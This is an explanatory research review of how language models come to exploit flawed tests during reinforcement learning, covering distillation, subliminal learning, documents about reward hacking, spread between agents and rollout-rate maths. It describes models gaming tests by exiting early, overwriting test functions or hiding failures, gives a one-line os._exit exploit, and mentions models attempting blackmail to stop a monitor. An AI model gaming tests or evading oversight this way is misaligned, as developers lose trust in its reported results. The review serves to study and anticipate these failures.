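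GPT-4o also hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less, though every model hacked more than it did after training with the system prompt kept. A reader of the post suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. Until someone does so, the role of the reasoning is plausible but unproven. In the post, training on honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt, but another reader objected to this comparison. Keeping the prompt may simply teach the model to hack when told to, so the comparison probably makes the honest data look more harmful than it is.

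The experiment found the effect in a single coding environment and a multiple-choice version of it, without reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Still, the result shows that checking a teacher's final code is not always enough, particularly if the developer generated the data with a different prompt.

### Subliminal learning

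Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the system prompt. The student often becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. One explanation is that the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, and learning those choices moves a student similar to the teacher towards the same preference.

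If a tendency to exploit tests spread in this way, even a perfect exploit filter would miss it. But the effect depends on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank sets how many independent directions the addition to each weight matrix can use) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student named the wolf about 50% of the time under the system prompt it had seen in training and 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

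Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that LoRA is responsible for subliminal learning. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect weakened steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Penalties that kept the weights close to their original values restored the effect at high ranks, and a much larger dataset produced it even with full fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the effect is not specific to LoRA, and large distillation datasets could make it more likely.

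Most of these experiments involve a simple preference, such as liking an animal, whereas getting round a test is more complex. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and transfer failed for a more complex statement about AI being superior to humans. The closest evidence comes from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), where a teacher agent preferred a particular unsafe action. The teacher produced trajectories on safe tasks that did not call for that action, and the researchers removed any that contained suspicious keywords. The student still inherited the preference, and auditing the examples one by one with a language model did not prevent this. The study did not train agents to exploit tests, but it shows that a preference for an action can transfer through filtered trajectories.

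Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the results in Countdown-Code. It works best when teacher and student share a base model, but here o4-mini taught Qwen and Llama models. Feng and colleagues did find transfer between different base models, though it was weak. More importantly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped hacking when Khalifa and colleagues removed the visible exploits. If o4-mini's honest solutions had carried a strong hidden tendency to hack, the model should still have hacked sometimes.

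### Where the teacher's exploits came from

Inheritance explains how an exploit entered a student's prior, but not where the teacher learned it. o4-mini may have learned to override tests during its own reinforcement learning. It is a reasoning model in the same series as o1, which Khalifa and colleagues give as an example of a model trained with verifiable rewards. They also cite work in which the related model o3-mini learned to rewrite grading scripts when it had access to the test files. But o4-mini could also have learned to override tests from human code, text about testing tools, or another model's outputs, and its behaviour in Countdown-Code does not show which.

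Each generation of models can make an inherited exploit much more common. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from data with about 1.2% exploits, and its exploit rate rose above 96% after reinforcement learning. If a developer then used it as a teacher and again filtered only by the tests the model returned, nearly every example for the next student would be an exploit. To find where the exploit began, researchers would need to count exploits in the outputs of saved copies of the first teacher from before and after its reinforcement learning.

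## Does knowing about exploits make a model find them sooner?

A model may have read that an exploit exists, or that models like it tend to cheat, without seeing worked examples like those in a teacher's solutions. To test the effect of such text, researchers generated tens of thousands of articles about reward hacking and trained models on them. The articles made exploits more likely, and in two experiments they probably helped reinforcement learning reach an exploit sooner or more reliably. But the articles were far more concentrated than anything in an ordinary pretraining corpus, so the results don't show where other models' exploits came from.

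### Descriptions and demonstrations

Suppose that a training system runs a model's solution under pytest and looks only at the exit code. A description of the flaw might be a sentence in an article: "The system records a pass if the program stops with code 0 before the first assertion." A demonstration would be a solution that uses it:

```python
import os

def solution(text):
    os._exit(0)
```

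Training on the demonstration directly raises the probability of this code, whereas training on the sentence raises the probability of similar sentences. The model still has to turn the idea into code when given a programming problem that does not mention exit codes. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model uses a fact from its training that is absent from the prompt.

Researchers study this question with synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on generated articles that state a claim as fact. In a study of multi-agent coding systems, Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models this way, starting from seven statements about reward hacking. For each statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 50 types of document, such as a news report or a blog post, and ten ideas for each type, then wrote up each idea up to 20 times. Of the up to 70,000 documents this could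 produce, 49,152 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones. The models trained on these as plain text, much as in pretraining.

The documents in such experiments can explain how a testing tool works, claim that models often cheat, or present cheating as acceptable. Each kind of content could raise the rate of exploits for a different reason, and most experiments combine at least two kinds.

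### Two opposed sets of documents

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (a different Hu from the one who led the multi-agent study) reported an early experiment, which they described as preliminary, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two opposed sets of documents. The first set describes a fictional world in which Claude always hacks when it gets the chance and Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable. In the second, Claude never hacks and the environments are secure. Both sets use the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains a demonstration, so a difference between the models trained on them should come mostly from the documents' claims rather than from exposure to the topic. The pro-hacking set was larger, at about 150 million tokens compared with 92 million, but most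 of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million.

The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set and then gave them tasks that encouraged shortcuts. One task asked for a persuasive phone review, and exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack. In the largest model of one series, the hacking rate was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after the pro-hacking documents and 3.5% after the anti-hacking ones. For a base model from Anthropic's Haiku line, the rates in the same order were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, the second-largest model did not hack more after the pro-hacking set, and the smallest did not hack less after the anti-hacking set. The criteria were also loose enough that an honest response could sometimes count as a hack.

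The coding test is more directly relevant to this question. The researchers first gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. They then gave the models short Python problems along with the grading code, which had a flaw that let a model overwrite the test function and comments that pointed this out. The model with pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of its answers, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents and 0.01% for the one with anti-hacking documents. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of its answers.

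The highest of these rates, 0.02%, matches Qwen3-4B's starting rate in the `run_tests()` environment. At that rate, a run with 256 rollouts per step would produce about one attempt every 20 steps. The pro-hacking documents would therefore make the first attempt come earlier, but only by a small fraction of a run that lasts hundreds of steps.

More realistic training removed the effect on test overwriting. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained copies of the models either on examples of good assistant behaviour or with reinforcement learning for being helpful, honest and harmless, and in every case test overwriting fell to zero or to a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some subtler effects remained, such as slightly more hacking on tasks like the phone review. After supervised training had made reward-seeking reasoning rare, the researchers also trained some models in a toy environment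 that rewarded both honest and hacked solutions. All the models came to hack more, and those trained on pro-hacking documents reasoned about maximising reward much more often than the others. The documents may therefore have a delayed effect, but this experiment measured reasoning on loosely defined tasks, not how soon a model found a coding exploit.

### Reinforcement learning after the documents

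Two studies from 2026 take models trained on such documents and train them further with reinforcement learning on coding problems with flawed tests. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the documents describe the early exit, the configuration file that hides failures, and returning an object that compares as equal to anything. Six of the seven statements underlying the documents describe such behaviour as misaligned. After the documents, the models trained on ordinary conversations filtered to exclude terms related to the exploits. Even so, all four models learned to exploit the tests within 500 steps of GRPO, so documents that condemn an exploit can still prepare a model to use it.

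Hu and colleagues also prepared Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning but no documents, and with documents but no reinforcement learning. All of these versions rarely passed even the flawed tests, and the researchers had to sample extra attempts to collect enough passing solutions for a later experiment. A model that regularly used any of the three exploits would have passed easily, so neither the documents nor reinforcement learning alone seems to have been enough to make these two models exploit the tests regularly.

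This is the best evidence so far that descriptions of an exploit affect whether a model learns it. The evidence is indirect because the researchers built these versions to study how hacking passes between agents, not to compare when hacking starts during training. A run without documents might also have found an exploit with another random seed or more steps. Documents may matter more for early exits and dishonest configuration files than for exploits closer to ordinary code, such as replacing `run_tests()`, which Qwen3-4B learned without documents.

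A model may also be unable to carry out an exploit that has been described to it. When the researchers explicitly told an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to use the configuration-file exploit, it rarely produced one that worked. Gemma-3-12B had much less trouble with the early exit, which takes a single line. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could learn the configuration-file exploit in reinforcement learning after reading about it, but it presumably made many faulty attempts before one earned a reward.

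In a separate set of runs, the system prompt described all three exploits, and the researchers varied only the wording about using them. It ranged from a request to hack to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. All four models learned to hack under every wording, although the prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it. Approval of hacking therefore seems to affect when models start, even when they all have the same information about the exploits.

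### Documents that approve of hacking

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the effect of documents that approve of hacking, though they were mainly interested in a different problem. Models that learn to hack in training sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by attempting blackmail or framing a colleague. Using a system prompt during training that presents hacking as acceptable can prevent this, and Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could do the same before training began.

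Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents that portray reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. One is written as a 2035 *Scientific American* essay about how the industry learned to welcome exploits. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary pretraining documents, and then trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. A correct program would fail these tests, but the model could pass by ending the process early or by returning the answers the tests expected.

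In nearly every run with the documents, the model was hacking after 10 to 15 of the 24 steps, sooner and more reliably than without them. In some runs it never learned to hack, but when it did, it hacked almost 100% of the time by the end, with or without the documents. There were only four runs per condition with the documents and five without, so the difference in reliability is quite uncertain.

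The runs that never learned to hack may never have sampled a working exploit, or may have sampled one once or twice but ended before training reinforced it enough. Honest solutions could not pass, so a run that never sampled a working exploit would never have earned the reward for passing. The two cases would look alike on a graph of hacking rates, and in either case a longer run might have ended differently.

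Jose and Stastny credit the faster learning to both knowledge of the exploits and a positive view of them. Knowledge is the weaker explanation, because the system prompt described both exploits in every condition, with an example of each. The documents were also fairly general, and the researchers suggest that a corpus about the specific exploits might have worked better for their original purpose. The positive view more likely made the difference, which would fit the effect of the prohibitions in the multi-agent study. But the comparison model was not trained on any extra documents, so the additional training itself could have had some effect.

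The documents did not have the main effect Jose and Stastny were testing for. The model described reward hacking favorably, even when another model argued against it. But after learning to hack, it misbehaved more widely than a model that had not been given the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can change what a model expresses without changing its deeper associations in the intended way. A model's stated opinion of an exploit is therefore a poor predictor of how later training will affect the model.

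### From generated documents to ordinary text

The three experiments show that changing a model's training text can change its behaviour, including, in the multi-agent study, whether it learns to exploit tests. They do not show that ordinary pretraining text supplied any particular exploit. The generated corpora repeat a few claims in thousands of forms and appear near the end of training. Hu, Wright and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the claims artificially prominent. Real descriptions of test exploits are scattered through a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens, along with much more text about honest programming.

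Documents can affect a model even when they make up a small share of its training data. Jose and Stastny diluted their documents to 1% of a set of about 150,000, or roughly 1,500 documents. Even before reinforcement learning, the resulting model misbehaved more than the original in one test, where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. That test does not involve coding exploits, and 1,500 documents on one theme is still a lot, but a similar experiment could measure how the documents' share of the data affects when hacking starts.

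Ordinary training seems to give models some knowledge of these exploits. When Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before reinforcement learning and without any generated documents, it identified the three exploits as hacks rather than legitimate techniques. But the questions described the exploits, and the correct answers explained how they work. Recognising an exploit in a multiple-choice question is much easier than thinking of it while solving an unrelated problem. The generated documents may help mostly by making knowledge a model already has more likely to come up when it is relevant.

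### Exploits passed between agents

A model can also learn about an exploit from its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Prompting tests the effect of context rather than training, but it allows a more direct comparison of demonstrations and descriptions.

Hu and colleagues used the trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which favoured the configuration-file exploit, as a teammate for other models. In one setting, each of the other models received three of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's solutions to other problems, with a note that they had passed the automated grader. In another, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a plan for the current problem and the other model implemented it in a single attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that exploited the tests.

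| Model | After seeing code | After seeing a plan |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 13.3% |

None of these models hacked when given plans from an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The two models that ignored the exploit in code examples used it when a plan called for it, so they could write it but did not pick it up from the examples. The Claude and Gemini models copied the exploit from code far more often than they used it when given plans. A plan is also an instruction, and only some of the plans proposed a hack, so the table does not isolate the difference between words and code, but it does show that neither leads to more hacking in every model.

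An exploit can also keep spreading after the first agent leaves. Suppose that each agent sees k passing solutions from the previous one, and that a small fraction x of those are hacks. The chance of seeing one hack is then about kx. If θ is the probability that an agent hacks after seeing one, hacks make up about kxθ of its attempts. If u is the probability that it passes honestly, the fraction of hacks among its own passing solutions is about

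x′ = (kθ / u) x.

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, the multiplier is about 0.6 if the agents solve 80% of problems honestly, so the fraction shrinks at each step. If they solve only 20% honestly, the multiplier is 2.5 and hacking spreads. Honest solutions dilute the exploits here as they do in test-filtered data. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, the early exit became more common, and comments defending it became more common and more persuasive.

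Seeing an accepted cheat in context can also lead a model to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to write special cases for it. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

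Vaid partly separated the effect of approval from that of knowing the method by changing only the label on the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line telling agents that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Approval therefore mattered, but most agents still used a method they had been told was rejected. Some agents cheated without an example. When lone agents were told only that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Information about the grading rule was apparently enough for many of the lone agents to work out a cheat.

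The effect depended on the cheat remaining in the conversation. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

In ordinary GRPO training, rollouts do not share information with one another, so an exploit spreads only through policy updates. If developers train agents that share a memory or a code repository, one accepted exploit could appear in many rollouts before the next update. Counting all of those rollouts would overstate how often the policy finds the exploit by itself.

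## How rare can an exploit be and still be found?

A training run will probably sample an exploit if the starting rate is well above one divided by the number of rollouts in the run. With 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts turns up within a few steps, while one that appears once in a billion will almost certainly never turn up unless training first makes it more likely. In the experiments that allow an estimate, sampling the first exploit was probably quick, and reinforcement took most of the time before onset. How long reinforcement takes depends on the starting rate, the task, the order of the problems and how easily the model can repeat the exploit.

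### The chance of sampling an exploit

Suppose that every rollout has the same probability p of containing a rewarded exploit, and that rollouts are independent. One rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, and N rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one exploit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is small, this probability is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so it depends only on pN, the expected number of exploits. The chance of seeing at least one exploit is 63% when pN is 1 and 95% when pN is 3.

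In the `run_tests()` environment, Qwen3-4B started with an exploit rate of 0.09%, and each training step had 256 rollouts. The chance of at least one exploit in the first step is 1 − 0.9991^256, or about 21%. It reaches 50% after about three steps (770 rollouts) and 95% after about 13. Hacking became common only after 80 to 100 steps, but the delay need not have come from finding the first exploit. At a constant rate of 0.09%, the run would have sampled about 18 exploits by step 80, and the chance of sampling none would be about one in 100 million.

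The next table applies the formula to rarer exploits. It compares a run of 200 steps at this batch size (51,200 rollouts) with the DeepSeek-R1 run, which had about 5.3 million rollouts.

| Starting rate | Rollouts for even odds | Chance in 51,200 rollouts | Chance in 5.3 million rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.09% | 770 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 40% | over 99.9% |
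| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 5% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million | 0.005% | 0.5% |

An exploit with a one-in-a-billion chance per rollout would need about 2.7 million steps of 256 rollouts to have an even chance of appearing. If one appeared in an ordinary run anyway, earlier updates would most likely have raised its probability. EleutherAI has suggested using the same reasoning as a safety check, since a model is very unlikely to learn a hack whose rate is many orders of magnitude too low for the number of rollouts in the run.

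### Where the assumptions fail

The 0.09% figure includes failed attempts, which earn no reward for passing, and doesn't separate them from successful ones. If half the attempts succeeded, the chance of at least one rewarded exploit would reach 50% after six steps and 95% after 26. If only one in ten succeeded, reaching those chances would take about 30 and 130 steps, and waiting for the first exploit could account for much of the delay before onset.

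Rates also differ between problems. When prompt i has its own exploit rate pᵢ and receives one rollout, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). Jones, Tong and colleagues use this formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to calculate the chance that a released model misbehaves at least once across many queries. In GRPO, several rollouts share each prompt, so unequal rates make exploits arrive in clusters. Suppose that 1% of the problems had an exploit rate of 9% and the rest had none. The average would still be 0.09%, but with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts each, the chance of at least one exploit in a given step would fall from 21% with equal rates to about 12%. The chance of having seen an exploit would reach 50% at about step six.

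In the most extreme case, all the exploits would come from a single problem, which the model would exploit about 89% of the time. A pass through the 992 training problems takes 62 steps, so that problem would first come up after about 31 steps on average, still well short of 80.

The formula is most reliable for the first few steps, because rollouts for the same prompt are independent draws within a step, but the policy changes between steps. The exploit's rate can rise before any exploit has earned a reward, for example because training reinforces correct solutions that happen to include their own `run_tests()`. The rate can also fall if the model settles on a different style of answer.

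### How long a rare word takes to spread

In part of its May 2026 experiments, Prime Intellect measured how a word's starting rate affects the time to onset. It asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded one arbitrary hidden word at a time, with no formatting rules. Each run had 100 steps and a batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
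|---|---:|---:|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that no starting rate is low enough to be safe and that rarity only delays a hack. The experiment doesn't support such a general claim, because its rarest word was almost twice as common as Qwen3-4B's test exploit and more than a million times as common as something that occurs once in a billion attempts.

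The low rates are also imprecise. All six rates match whole-number counts out of 640, which suggests they came from a sample of 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times, and the true order of the three could easily be different. Prime Intellect reports that above about 1%, each doubling of the starting rate saves three to five steps, and that below 1%, an early "search" phase takes most of the time. The company says the relationship flattens below 1%, but "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper", and three words are too few to establish the relationship's shape.

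Most of the "search" delay probably came after "Tuesday" first appeared, while the word was still so rare that each update contained little evidence of its value. By the formula, the wait for that first appearance was short. At a rate of 0.16% and 128 stories per step, the chance of seeing the word at least once is about 18% in a single step and 95% within about 15 steps.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that the policy makes a single choice, to include the word with probability p, and that this choice alone determines the reward. With large groups, GRPO raises the log odds of the word at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the reward, √(p(1 − p)). Solving for the time it takes to get from a starting rate p₀ to one half gives

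T = c [ √((1 − p₀)/p₀) − √(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ],

where the constant c depends on the learning rate. For a rare word this is roughly c/√p₀, so a word that is four times rarer takes about twice as long. With c = 3, the model gives 9 steps for "forgotten", 23 for "midnight", 43 for "ocean", 54 for "copper" and 75 for "Tuesday". That is a fair match for the first four and too short for "Tuesday". In real training the groups are small, and most contain no example of a very rare word. Those groups provide no push towards it, which makes the early climb even slower.

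### Why a working exploit is harder than a word

A word can appear almost anywhere and is rewarded as soon as it does, but a test exploit usually has several parts that must all be right. If an exploit needed four unusual choices, each with an independent 5% chance, the complete exploit would appear once in 160,000 rollouts, and incomplete versions would earn nothing. But the parts of familiar code are not independent. A model that has written `def run_tests():` is likely to finish the function properly, so the overall rate is much higher than it would be if each part were an independent choice.

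A model may have to change other parts of a story to fit in even a single rewarded word. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the rates of nine other words it was tracking shifted by more than five percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20 points. The model had apparently moved to a different kind of story in which a weekday was less out of place. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such shift, because the word fits into a forest story as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves.

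A model can also include a word in its answer and still do the task, whereas a wrong program with a fake test function competes with honest solutions for the same reward. The number of steps to onset in the word experiment is therefore a poor guide to how long a code exploit would take from the same starting rate. In EleutherAI's djinn environment, models learned unprompted hacks slowly or not at all, which shows that a rare hack does not always take over quickly.

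### The same starting rate with different onsets

Prime Intellect says that the starting rate can predict when a hack emerges. Deng and colleagues found in their October 2026 study that the starting rate alone does not determine onset. The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. In the forest stories, the model and the task stayed the same while the starting rate varied about 500-fold, enough for its effect to be visible despite most other influences. Deng and colleagues varied model size, problem order, learning rate and other settings, covering 33 combinations in 325 runs with more than 19.3 million rollouts.

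Prime Intellect's own results show the same thing when the word stays fixed. In another set of runs, it rewarded "silver", kept the prompts identical, and changed only how it scored the visible formatting task. When an answer had to pass every formatting check to earn any credit, the model almost never succeeded at the visible task, and "silver" reached half of the answers after 38 steps. When each of seven checks earned partial credit, the model could keep improving at the visible task, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach half. The starting rate was the same in both cases, so competition from the visible task roughly doubled the time.

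Changing the order of the problems had a similarly large effect in code training. Deng and colleagues compared eight orderings of the same set. Four were ordinary, such as a random order or one that put the most frequently hacked problems first or last. The researchers designed the other four to delay hacking and selected them with their simulator. On average, the designed orders delayed onset by 96.6%, and the model wrote slightly more correct programs before hacking took over. All eight runs began with the same model, so its average starting rate cannot explain the difference.

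Judging by the formula, better odds of discovery probably explain little of the earlier onset in runs with more rollouts per problem, although Deng and colleagues give that explanation. With 16 problems in each step, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem raises the total per step from 256 to 1,024. At a starting rate of 0.09%, the typical wait for the first exploit falls from three steps to one. The starting rate in Deng and colleagues' runs is probably at least that high, since they use the same environment and also count correct programs with weakened tests. Any speedup of more than a few steps must therefore come mostly from reinforcement.

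Larger groups do reinforce a rare exploit more strongly. A lone success among 64 rollouts has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 3.9 among 16, and four times as many exploits appear in each step. Even if the update averages over all the rollouts, the expected push towards the exploit is about twice as strong.

The hacking rate partway through a run is also not enough to predict when hacking will take off. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, a measure of how well the model could recognise and reason about the flawed reward rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did. Among checkpoints with similarly low hacking rates, those that scored higher on this measure went on to hack more and sooner.

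### Predicting onset before a run

Deng and colleagues built their simulator, SimHack, because the starting rate was not enough. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack or anything else. At every simulated step, it draws outcomes for the problems in the batch and updates the probabilities for all problems. In simplified form, the update is

S(t+1) ∝ α S(t) + β,

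where S(t) holds the current probabilities, and α and β depend on the outcomes just drawn. The α term multiplies tendencies that already exist. The β term can raise hacking on a problem where it was almost absent, because hacks on other problems earned a reward. A run therefore doesn't need to discover the exploit separately on every problem.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, then gave it the starting rates of the larger Qwen3-4B and used it to predict that model's onset under eight training settings. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. When the researchers instead used five real runs of each setting to predict the median of five others, the average error was 23.5%. One setting had an error of zero in both comparisons, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts before training ended. Without that setting, the averages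 are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

The size of the second error shows how much onset varies by chance, even when the model and settings are identical. A difference of ten or twenty steps between two of the words in the forest experiment may therefore mean little. The simulator's success also shows that starting rates, combined with the training settings, help predict onset, at least within one environment. The simulator was not tested on new loopholes.

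### Discoverable and exploitable flaws

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish how soon a policy finds a flaw (discoverability) from how quickly its use of the flaw then grows (exploitability). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and health questions, not code. One language model graded answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for itself.

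To explain the differences in discoverability, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. This is the odds of the feature among good answers divided by its odds among the rest, so a value above 1 means good answers had the feature more often.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Health questions | Polite tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
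| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that were more common in good answers began to spread earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, and gives less reinforcement to a feature that is more common in bad answers. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from six runs, but it is consistent with how a harmless `run_tests()` can spread through correct solutions.

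"Discoverability" is a slightly misleading name for this measure, because onset is dated from the point at which the feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the two rewards had moved apart. Calculating an odds ratio also requires examples of the feature, so the model was presumably already praising itself in the first 60 steps, hundreds of steps before the onset of self-praise. The late onsets therefore seem to reflect slow early reinforcement more than a long wait for the first example. With the same starting model, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved onset for the rewarded words on health questions from step 133 to step 70.

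No hacking emerged in two other settings, a polite tone in the instruction tasks and a fixed format in the health tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how rare these features are and expect that hacking would take much longer training to emerge. That is plausible, but they did not run the longer training.

Features that were harder to produce were harder to exploit. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of 300 trials for words, tone and self-praise, but in only 66% for the format. The format spread slowly in the instruction tasks, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers whatever the size of the bonus. The configuration-file exploit that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rarely got to work, even when told to use it, may be a similar case in code. A model could sample a working version of such an exploit early in training and still take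 a long time to produce it reliably.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

The formula also gives an upper bound on the exploit rate when a sample contains no exploits. If the true rate were above about 3/n, a sample of n rollouts would contain at least one exploit more than 95% of the time. Finding none in 1,024 rollouts therefore only rules out rates above about 0.3%. An exploit at a third of that rate would still appear within a few steps of training.

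Jones and colleagues developed a way to estimate the risk from behaviours that do not appear in a test sample. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single response shows the behaviour. They can measure this for very rare responses by choosing a specific text and calculating the model's probability of producing it, token by token, without sampling it. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

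To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose that the top one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. If every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, the top one in 10,000 will have an exponent of −2.25, or a probability of about 0.6%, and the top one in 100,000 will reach about 2%. In practice, the researchers extrapolate this pattern by transforming the probabilities to −log(−log p), fitting a straight line to the ten highest values, and extending it to larger numbers of queries.

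They tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all queries, and with 1,000 test queries these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Because each forecast relies on only ten values, it can change a lot with the choice of test queries.

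A developer could use the same approach before reinforcement learning by measuring an exploit's rate on 1,000 problems and forecasting the highest rate among 100,000. The problem with the highest rate is the most likely source of the first exploit. Jones and colleagues studied fixed models, though, and assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. Reinforcement learning changes the model after every step, so the forecast would apply only near the start of a run. It would also miss exploits that nobody thought to measure, and if it relied on the probability of one specific text, it would underestimate an exploit that the model can write in many ways. A forecast that was off by a factor of 20 could still rule out finding a one-in-a-billion exploit in a run of 51,200 rollouts. For an exploit with a rate of one in 100,000, the same error could put the chance of finding it anywhere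 from 3% to near certainty.

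## How do temperature, entropy and exploration bonuses affect the discovery of exploits?

Developers can make a model explore more widely without changing the model they start from by raising the sampling temperature, keeping the policy's entropy from collapsing, or adding a bonus for unusual answers. In theory, temperature alone can change an exploit's starting rate by several orders of magnitude. The effect on a real coding run is much less clear, because these settings also change how often the model finds honest solutions and how strongly training reinforces them. No published coding experiment appears to have varied temperature or entropy and recorded when the first exploit occurred.

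### What temperature does to a rare choice

At each position in a response, the model computes a score ℓ, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(τ) = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. This amounts to raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

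Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the model continues with honest code with probability 0.999 and starts an exploit with probability 0.001. At a temperature of 1.2, the power 1/T is about 0.83 and the exploit's probability rises to about 0.0032, roughly three times higher. At 0.6, the power is about 1.67 and the probability falls to about 0.00001, roughly 100 times lower.

If an exploit needs several unlikely choices, these factors multiply. The table compares a single choice with probability 0.001 to three independent choices with probability 0.01 each.

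| Temperature | One choice at 0.001 | Three choices at 0.01 each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 360 million |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1.2 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 104,000 |

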